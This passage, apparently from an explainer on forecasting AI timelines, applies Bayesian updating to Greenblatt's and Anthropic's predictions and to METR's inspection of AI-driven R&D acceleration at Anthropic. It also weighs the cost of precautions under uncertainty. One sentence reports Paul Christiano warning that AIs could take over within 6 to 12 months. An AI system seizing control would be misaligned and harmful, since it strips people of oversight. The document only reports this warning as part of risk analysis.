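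Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The autumn evidence therefore favors Anthropic's view more than the spring evidence did. But the December milestone still seemed some way off. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

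#### A milestone that arrived too early for everyone

On the reconstructed schedule, AI would become able to complete huge software projects from scratch in October or November 2026, provided the results were easy to check. Greenblatt's example was rewriting the Rust compiler, the program that turns code in the Rust programming language into something a computer can run. But by March, Claude had written a compiler for another language, C, almost entirely by itself. Although that compiler may not have met his performance standard, he now thought AI could complete about half of such projects if they would take a person between a month and several years and needed few new ideas.

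He had expected AI's time horizon on these projects to be about four times METR's figure, but it now looked more like twenty times. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that individual mistakes matter less because the AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until the tests pass. The AI's judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing was improving much more slowly.

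So AI was months ahead of the same schedule on one kind of task and behind it on another. This makes it harder to test a forecast with milestones, because the best milestones are easy to check, and AI is especially good at tasks that are easy to check. Ajeya Cotra noticed this too in August, when she scored ten of her forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad but was still far from being able to organize a wedding. She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify.

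### Deciding beforehand how to react

In the same November 2025 post, Greenblatt described how he would revise his forecast in several cases. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move to slightly later dates. If AI met the June milestones, he would move his median for full automation of AI research to about mid-2029, and he would give powerful AI a 15% chance by early 2027 and a 50% chance by the start of 2031. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the reconstructed schedule, he would move to earlier dates, and he thought Anthropic should probably move to later ones.

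Progress in the first half of the year fits the last case. By April, Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. This was the direction he had planned, but he didn't wait until June. His main reasons included the giant software projects and a run of models that had exceeded his expectations, and he would have been wrong to ignore them just because they weren't on his list. A plan like this makes it harder to explain away a result, but it can't anticipate all the relevant evidence.

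The measurements can also fail when they matter most. METR's tests stopped giving reliable results at about 16 hours, just as the two forecasts were diverging. Greenblatt had warned that it might happen by the end of 2026. For the hypothetical machine, the two sides should agree on a backup test in case the prototype's results are inconclusive.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Anthropic's intermediate prediction came from Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took "code" to mean all the code that anyone produces. On that reading, the prediction had not come true after six months, although ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* pointed out that the share would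 be hard to measure across many industries.

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt checked the easier version of Amodei's prediction, which covers only Anthropic's own code. After a little over seven months, AI was perhaps writing most of that code, and some teams had reached 90%. The prediction might have been true if one counted every short script that an AI wrote and ran once. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 90% by a reasonable definition would take nine to fifteen months, while he took Amodei's median to have been about four and a half.

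Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Anthropic's Boris Cherny said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. But in June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote just over 80% of the code going into its products. Its leaders estimated that the share was over 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. The prediction came true within about ten months on a loose count, but may still not have come true after fourteen on a strict one. Either way, the wait was at least twice as long as Amodei's median, though not years longer. Daring Fireball had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it, but a year later its *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that AI might well be writing 90% of the world's new code.

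Even an exact share of AI-written code would be a poor measure of how productive the programmers are. In late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, employees said it made them only 20% to 40% faster. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Some of the code may have been for jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, and human review had become a bottleneck at the company.

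Suppose an engineer used to spend 40% of her time writing code and the rest on planning, meetings and checking results. If AI now writes all of her code instantly, the same work takes 60% as long. She is about 1.7 times as productive, far short of ten times, even though AI's share of the code has gone from zero to 100%.

The code prediction was also a poor test of when powerful AI would arrive, because AI could write nearly all the code under either forecast. Suppose that AI writing 90% of the code at Anthropic by mid-2026 was 95% likely if powerful AI was coming by early 2027, and 70% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which would raise Greenblatt's probability from 6% to only 8%.

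### What if the date passes?

If three years pass without a machine and the outside forecaster has no other evidence, he can update the weight he gives the party's timeline using the two timelines alone. Out of a hundred situations like this one, the party's timeline is better in 20, and in 10 of those there is still no machine after three years. His own is better in the other 80, and about 76 of those still have no machine. The weight on the party's timeline is therefore 10 out of 86, or about 12%. After five years, about 4 of the 20 and 69 of the 80 still have no machine, so the weight is about 5%.

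| Years without a machine | Weight on the informed party | Forecaster's median wait from then | Median wait on the party's own timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 19.5% | 10.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 3 | 12% | 10.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 5% | 11.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 0.8% | 13.2 years | 1.8 years |

After five years, the forecaster expects the remaining wait to be slightly longer than the whole wait he expected at the start. This is reasonable because he has lost confidence in the early date and his own timeline has a long right tail. Similarly, a party that honestly follows its own timeline will say after three years that the machine is a year and a half away, and will say the same after five. A postponed date is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith.

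The miss at three years is only weak evidence against the party's forecast, because the party itself gave a miss a 50% chance. The outside forecaster gave it about 95%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.9 in his favor. If the party had been 95% sure the technology would arrive by then, the ratio would be 19, and the weight on the party's forecast would fall to about 1%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how confident the party was to judge how much the miss should count.

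People may face this situation with powerful AI in July 2027. If it obviously hasn't arrived by then, the likelihood ratio in favor of Greenblatt's 6% forecast will again be about 1.9, assuming Anthropic meant a 50% chance, or 1.4 if it meant one third. Greenblatt warned against updating too much on this failure alone. January 2029 would be a better test, because Anthropic's submission to the government suggested about an 80% chance by then. A miss at that point would favor a skeptic who said 25% by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4.

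The forecast should also have changed before its date. Greenblatt reasoned that anyone who gave even odds for early 2027 presumably put more than 25% on powerful AI before October 2026. If someone put exactly 25% on that and October arrived without powerful AI, 25 of their remaining 75 percentage points would have been on the next few months. Without any other news, their 50% should have fallen to 33%.

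Forecasters usually have other news to consider. If the prototype worked in the first year but there is still no machine after three, the forecaster should count both facts. Treating them as separate pieces of evidence gives the party a weight of about 38%, nearly twice its starting weight, even though its date has passed.

#### A date that keeps moving

Repeated misses are stronger evidence than a single miss that the party's probabilities are unreliable. Suppose the outside forecaster thinks the party is equally likely to be reliable, so that its 50% means 50%, or habitually early, so that its 50% means 10%. One miss is 1.8 times as likely from a habitually early party, so it raises the probability that the party is habitually early from 50% to 64%. If the party renews its three-year forecast each time it expires and misses four times in a row, the ratio is 1.8 to the fourth power, or about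 10.5, and the probability rises to 91%.

The four forecasts have to cover different periods. A party that says "three years" every January for ten years will have missed ten times by the end of the twelfth year. But the forecasts overlap, and those twelve years contain only four separate three-year periods. Treating the ten misses as independent would give a likelihood ratio of over 350, far more than the evidence supports.

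How the party responds to a miss also matters. Greenblatt wrote that he would keep more weight on the views of people with short timelines if they made intermediate predictions and admitted when these failed. A maker that says its new engine overheated, and that this adds two years, gives the outside forecaster something to check. If the maker changes the year in its presentation without explanation, the forecaster learns only that the old date was wrong.

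### Should one move before the evidence arrives?

A forecaster who expects to change his mind in a particular direction should already have done so. The averaging rule for an expert's possible announcements applies to any future evidence: today's probability must equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible ones. If a test has two possible results:

> P(event) = P(pass) × P(event, given a pass) + P(fail) × P(event, given a fail)

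The prototype test follows this rule. Before the test, the outside forecaster gives the party a 20% chance of being right. He thinks the prototype has a 70% chance of working if the party is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong, which makes 26% overall. The party's weight therefore has a 26% chance of rising to 54% and a 74% chance of falling to 8%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 20%, the weight he started with. He will probably move his forecast to later dates after the test, but he shouldn't do so now, because the less likely revision, toward the party's earlier date, would be much bigger.

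Greenblatt made the same point about his own timeline, which he expected to lengthen slightly if 2026 went as he predicted. This was consistent because there was some chance that he would shorten it a lot instead. A forecaster can therefore make several small revisions in the same direction without having made a mistake, but a long run of large ones, such as the AI skeptics made, suggests an error.

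People who follow a fast-moving technology often break the rule that today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later. Suppose the outside forecaster gives the machine a 14% chance of existing five years from now. He also thinks that after next year's demonstrations there is a 70% chance he will raise his forecast for the same date to 25%, and a 30% chance he will lower it to 10%. The average is 20.5%, so he should say about 20% today. If he stays at 14% until he has seen the demonstrations, he is ignoring how he already expects them to change his forecast.

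The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to the median, which can be expected to drift. In the table, if there is no machine by year three, which the forecaster considered about 86% likely at the start, his median date moves from 11 years after the announcement to almost 14. In the other 14% of cases, the machine arrives by then and the date moves much earlier.

The rule can also show whether planned revisions make sense. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, rising to perhaps 15% if AI met the June milestones. If he gave AI a 10% chance of meeting them, he must have expected to drop only to about 5% if it missed them. That is a surprisingly small drop, since AI would then have less than a year to catch up. For the probability to fall to 2%, he would have had to give AI about a 30% chance of meeting the milestones, which is hard to reconcile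 with his much slower forecast. He may have thought that a breakthrough could still come late. But he also said that he had thought less about powerful AI than about the automation of AI research, so the 15% may have been a rough guess.

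## What does an independent check from inside add?

When the informed party reported a successful laboratory result, the outside forecaster raised his probability of a machine within three years from 5.4% to 26%. He would have raised it to 59% if he had seen the result himself, but he thought there was a 10% chance that the party would report such a result falsely. An inspector with no stake in the date can close most of that gap. If the party lets her into the laboratory and she can catch nine out of ten false reports, the chance that the party makes a false report and she confirms it is 1%. Her confirmation would then raise the likelihood ratio from 6 to 19 and the forecaster's probability to 52%.

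Even a perfect inspector would leave him at 59%. She could confirm that the result is real, but his remaining doubt is about whether the result means the machine is close.

METR carried out this kind of inspection at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within five days, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

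### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to the end of October, doing the work of two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's internal analyses of how much AI was speeding it up.

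METR had seen much less when it criticized Anthropic's case in May. Its non-public evidence then was mainly a supplementary document. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this document contained an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and details of the staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing, and its overly coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it fully, which is roughly what METR found in the autumn.

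The autumn access also had limits. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help must have prevented many misunderstandings, but it also meant that METR saw some of the evidence as Anthropic's specialists had arranged it.

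Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose any removals, say whether its findings depended on the missing information, and publish its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

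Readers therefore have to take METR's word for most of the evidence instead of Anthropic's. METR has less to gain from a particular answer, since it runs on donations and wasn't paid for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It still has some stake, because it needs the companies' goodwill to get access, and people who expect AI to advance quickly may be more likely to work there. But METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends partly on how fast computing power grows. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected one. This makes it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it wanted to find one.

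METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Someone who read all of it might still disagree with METR, and outsiders can't tell how likely that is.

### How much faster, and how much of it is due to AI?

METR compared Anthropic's current rate of progress with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was now improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, though they disagreed among themselves. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

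The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical noise in one method. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis.

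With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of baseline matters because the result is a ratio. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, its progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the company's normal pace was 13.5 points a year, the figure is 1.4. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, and lists unusually slow early growth at Anthropic as one possible reason.

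METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same 80% to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6. The true range is wider because the 80% is also a guess.

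#### Why METR gave little weight to the staff's own estimates

In informal Slack polls in October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

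Greenblatt's rough formula from April gives an estimate of how far off the polls may be. If AI made Anthropic's staff work 12 times as fast, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. A 1.7-fold speedup in progress would require staff to work only about 3.7 times as fast. This suggests that employees may have overstated their gains about threefold.

When METR (2026) published its own survey about AI use in May, it had cautioned that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately. It still considered surveys a useful complement to other evidence, partly because they are cheap. At Anthropic, METR could compare what people said with test scores, computing power and spending, which an outsider who read only the survey could not do.

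### What had Anthropic already said?

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

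If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the public sentence was literally true, but it would also have been true of 1.2, a much less alarming figure. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public report as a whole understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

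A company has reason to make its progress sound fast when talking to investors, but it may have reason to make it sound slow in a risk report, where a high figure can mean that it has crossed a limit it set for itself. Nobody has shown that this affected Anthropic's wording. But a forecaster who automatically discounted the August statement as hype would have moved further from METR's estimate.

Anthropic later published more specific figures. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a speedup of at least 1.5. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

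### How far did forecasters move?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, all of the co-authors thought one would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed development.

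The speedup was a surprise by the group's own forecasts, since even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet in a July note added to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), they had estimated that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The July figure averages many quantitative predictions, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research.

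The group forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speedup that comes with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
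| Keep only those runs of the group's model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The group also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives a date in 2027 if improvements in software alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

The methods behind these dates share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent estimates would be. Some take METR's estimate as an input, and others use Anthropic's figures or its employees' answers, including the kind of self-report that METR considered very weak. If METR overestimated the acceleration because the index favors tasks that are easy to check, several of these dates would be too early for the same reason.

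Lifland's revision was large. If he had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving by the end of 2027 at 10%, moving to 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 9, three times that of the leased factory. The group says METR's report was the biggest reason for its new forecasts, but not the only one.

Other people changed their views at about the same time. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until safety and security were in a much better state. Mowshowitz also lists Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano on his podcast, among those who revised their timelines. Christiano's statement can't be compared directly with Lifland's median, because "could" doesn't give a probability and a takeover isn't the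 same event as the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

These people are mostly reacting to one source, like the engineers who repeated what their chief had said. An outside forecaster who has already revised his forecast because of METR's report therefore shouldn't revise it by the same amount again for each of them. He can still learn from their revisions how experts interpret METR's findings.

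### Should they have moved months earlier?

Mowshowitz thinks many of these revisions were overdue. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote, and he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work.

The rule against foreseeable updates lets us express this complaint as a calculation. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 15% chance by the end of 2027. He would raise this to 55% if an inspector confirmed that AI had doubled the pace of progress, and lower it to 10% if she didn't. His 15% is consistent with those updates only if he thinks the chance of confirmation is about 11%. If he thinks it is 60%, his forecast should be 37% before the inspection.

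By this test, the AI Futures Project was at least roughly consistent, since its model treated a speedup of this size as very unlikely. The mistake, if there was one, was in considering it so unlikely. The public evidence by the end of September was stronger than that:

- In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's public statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.
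- In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was making its research significantly faster.
- In September, it published the figure of at least 1.5.

By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' output makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That speedup was already at the upper end of what Greenblatt had expected for all of 2026. But Kwa assumed that each line of code was as valuable as before, and he noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him. Anthropic had also said that counting lines of code almost certainly overstated the gain.

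Forecasters had other good reasons to wait for better evidence. The public test results were ambiguous and could be read as a single jump at Mythos with otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz doubted that reading but calls it a valid claim, and the newer internal models that ruled it out were not public. In the spring, Todd had thought the most plausible explanations for Mythos were luck or one unusually large training run.

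Mowshowitz's objection is partly right. A forecaster should have moved part of the way by the end of September, and anyone who waited for an outside body to confirm the companies' claims before moving at all was in effect giving those claims a likelihood ratio of 1. But a further move in November was also reasonable, because the inspection confirmed the figures, attributed most of the speedup to AI and extended the trend with unreleased models. The private version of Anthropic's August report preceded METR's publication by less than three months, which fits the estimate that insiders' information is worth about 2.5 months.

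The objection is also easier to make now that METR has confirmed the companies' claims. Someone who always accepted such claims immediately would have been right sooner this time, but would also have believed the prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Forecasters who want to avoid the same objection next time could write down now what they expect that analysis to show.

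### How far is a doubling from full automation?

METR's inspection greatly reduces the chance that Anthropic made up its acceleration or measured it carelessly. It provides much less evidence about when the acceleration will lead to full automation. For example, the makers of the hypothetical machine have fifteen units of work left and have been completing one a year. Suppose an inspector confirms that they are now completing two a year.

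| What happens to the pace from now on | Time until the machine is finished |
|---|---|
| It returns to one unit a year after one year | 14 years |
| It stays at two units a year | 7.5 years |
| It doubles every year | 2.6 years |

The inspector's measurement is equally accurate in all three cases. The forecaster can choose between them only by judging what caused the faster pace and whether the cause will last. He also needs to know that fifteen units are left, and nobody knows the equivalent number for AI research.

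METR found some support for continued acceleration. It saw no significant shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its latest view. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't examine the part of the report most relevant to whether progress will keep accelerating.

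Past accelerations have also had causes that don't compound. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI ability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it credited to reasoning models. A new method can raise the rate of progress without making it keep rising. Reasoning models are unlikely to explain much of METR's result by themselves, because OpenAI released the first one in September 2024 and most of METR's baseline period came after that. But Anthropic could have found another such method in late 2025, when METR thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal.

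The speedup so far also seems to come mainly from AI helping people, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was assisting research more than making fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The earliest date in the AI Futures Project's table, February 2027, comes from runs of its model in which AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That assumption may be consistent with McCandlish's summary that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own, because the median researcher may not make them either. But it is a strong assumption about AI's current abilities, and the model would give a later date if AI's taste were worse.

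#### Tests and real work

Technology writer Ramez Naam disputes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks show how useful AI is in practice. He argues that they favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their employees use AI. He finds that the length of task AI completed 80% of the time in OpenAI's real internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

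This is the best reason to doubt that progress on Anthropic's index will soon lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher, since research is full of badly specified problems. It doesn't contradict METR's main finding, which covers only well-specified tasks. Naam also used little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's progress on real work could have been slower than Anthropic's. METR accepts that the index may overestimate the acceleration because it focuses on checkable tasks. It adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates have recently risen further.

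#### Did the forecasts move too far?

A forecaster can accept METR's report and still think the revisions were too large. Mowshowitz has complained about late updates, but he also worries that some people are now overreacting. He gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

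A forecaster can overreact by treating the 1.7-fold speedup as an established fact. Suppose he had given a speedup of at least 1.7 a 4% chance. He thinks an inspection like METR's would produce an estimate that high 70% of the time if the speedup were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After the report, he should give it only a 23% chance. If he lowers the 10% to 1%, he should give it a 74% chance. The version of the AI Futures model that keeps only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup shows what would follow if the figure were right, so he should weigh its date of February 2027 alongside the dates for smaller speedups.

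But the original 4% may have been the mistake. It came from a model of how AI affects research, and if that model was wrong, its low probability is not a good reason to dismiss a measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model's structure and assumptions, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Until someone can explain the error, a forecaster has good reason to move toward 2027 and to put less trust in any model's precise date.

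## What should one do while it is unclear who is right?

METR's inspection changed many forecasts, but people still disagree about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, and anyone planning for the next few years can't wait for them to agree. Often a planner only needs to know whether the probability of an early arrival is high enough to justify preparing, which depends on how much effort preparation takes and how much harm it would prevent.

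### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a firm will lose $10 million if the hypothetical machine arrives within three years and the firm isn't ready. It can prevent the whole loss by spending $1 million now, for instance on renting equipment for a few years instead of buying it. If p is the probability that the machine arrives in time to cause the loss, doing nothing costs p × $10 million on average, and preparing costs $1 million whatever happens. Writing C for the cost of the precaution and L for the loss, the firm should prepare if:

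> p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Here C/L is 0.1, so the threshold is 10%. At the outside forecaster's original 5.4%, doing nothing costs $540,000 on average, and the precaution isn't worth taking. At the 18.5% he reached by treating the informed party's claim as evidence, doing nothing costs $1.85 million on average, so the precaution saves $850,000. But the smallest revision that fits the new probability moved his median only from 15 years to 12.2. A firm that looked only at the median would have seen a small change in a distant date and probably done nothing.

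The rule comes from weather forecasting. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose about $60 of work, and a wolf would kill about $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his warnings could be false.

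The firm doesn't need a precise weight for the informed party's timeline either. In a weighted average of the forecasts, the chance of a machine within three years passes 10% once that timeline has a weight of about 0.10. Two advisers who give it weights of 0.15 and 0.6 disagree a lot about the future, but both should recommend the precaution. Their disagreement would matter if they discounted the party's 50% to 20% because of its poor record, since it would then take a weight above 0.31 to justify the precaution.

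All of this assumes that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would double to 20%, and the firm should not buy it even at 18.5%. Finding a precaution that works may be the main difficulty with AI. Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. An enormous potential loss doesn't justify a precaution that would barely reduce it, though it may justify measures that give people more time to find a better one.

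### A large loss doesn't make the event more likely

If the firm stood to lose $100 million and the precaution still cost $1 million, the threshold would be 1%. In that case, the firm should have prepared before the informed party said anything, but the larger loss would be no reason to think an early machine more likely. Someone who raises the probability because an early machine would be a disaster counts the loss twice, once in p and once in L.

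An outside forecaster who said 19% instead of 5% to be safe would persuade the first firm to buy a $1 million precaution worth only $540,000 to it. He would also mislead people with different interests, such as another firm that hopes to buy the machine and might put off replacing its worn-out equipment because of the inflated figure.

As Roulston and Smith point out, a forecaster who says only whether to expect something is making assumptions about the listeners' costs. Giving a probability instead leaves the decision to them. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) compared a single best forecast of rain in Europe with a set of forecasts that gave a probability. People for whom protection was either very cheap or very expensive would have done better to ignore the single forecast and rely on how often it usually rains. The probabilities were more useful than the single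 forecast at every ratio of the cost of protection to the potential loss. Nobody can check probabilities for a new machine against many past cases, as weather forecasters can for rain, but a listener who hears only "three years" has the same problem as someone given the single forecast.

### What does a long project lose?

A project can still be worth starting even if it might not pay off before the early date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord explains why he stopped believing that he should rule out writing another book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, selling, writing, publishing and the time people take to read it. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so even if the book would be worthless in that case, it still has about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

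The same calculation works for the hypothetical machine. Consider a project that pays off all at once after five years, and pays nothing if the machine arrives first. The project keeps 86% of its value on the outside forecaster's original timeline and 74% on the revised one. Revising the timeline in response to the informed party's announcement therefore lowers the project's value by about a seventh. If the project was the firm's best option by a wider margin than that, it still is.

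A project that pays gradually loses only the income due after the machine arrives. If a factory would earn the same amount in each of the next ten years, the firm should expect to lose about 15% of those earnings on the original timeline and about 24% on the revised one. So the same 18.5% can justify a $1 million precaution without justifying cancelling the factory. The plant meant to last forty years is different because most of its income would come after the machine had probably arrived.

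In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. It could still be the right choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He thinks people overestimate this loss because they imagine feeling like a "chump" when AI makes years of work obsolete.

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. He bases this on the observation that a person's best option is often several times better than the next, but he has no data for it. He also worried that there wasn't time to write his earlier book, *The Precipice*, and it came out early enough to influence many people. But that one success doesn't show how likely the book was to come out in time.

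### Hedging against an early date or betting on it

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because people will be least prepared for it. Betting on early arrival, by contrast, means acting as though it were certain. He thinks governments hedge far too little. People who already work on the risks of AI may be betting instead, but he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

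His example is a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, since there would be no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the extra years if it gets them.

Greenblatt replied in the comments on Ord's essay that most people in the field should focus on short timelines anyway. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. But his argument depends at least as much on leverage, meaning how much good the work does if AI arrives when the work assumed it would. He thinks leverage is higher on short timelines because fewer people are preparing for them, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has barely changed. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain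 more useful if AI takes longer than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI came sooner.

How valuable short-timeline work must be to justify choosing it depends on the chance that AI comes early and on how much of the work is still useful if AI comes late. If a month on a long project is worth 1 when AI takes more than five years and 0 otherwise, Ord's 20% chance of early arrival makes that month worth 0.8 on average. To match it, a month of work that helps only if AI comes early would have to be worth 4 in that case. With a 50% chance of early arrival, it would have to be worth only 1. If the short-timeline work is also worth 0.5 when AI comes late, it needs to be worth only 2 in the early case on Ord's figures. Greenblatt's claim that the work carries over is therefore as important to his case as his shorter timeline. This comparison is rough because the two men's probabilities are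 for different events.

#### Does the leverage argument hold?

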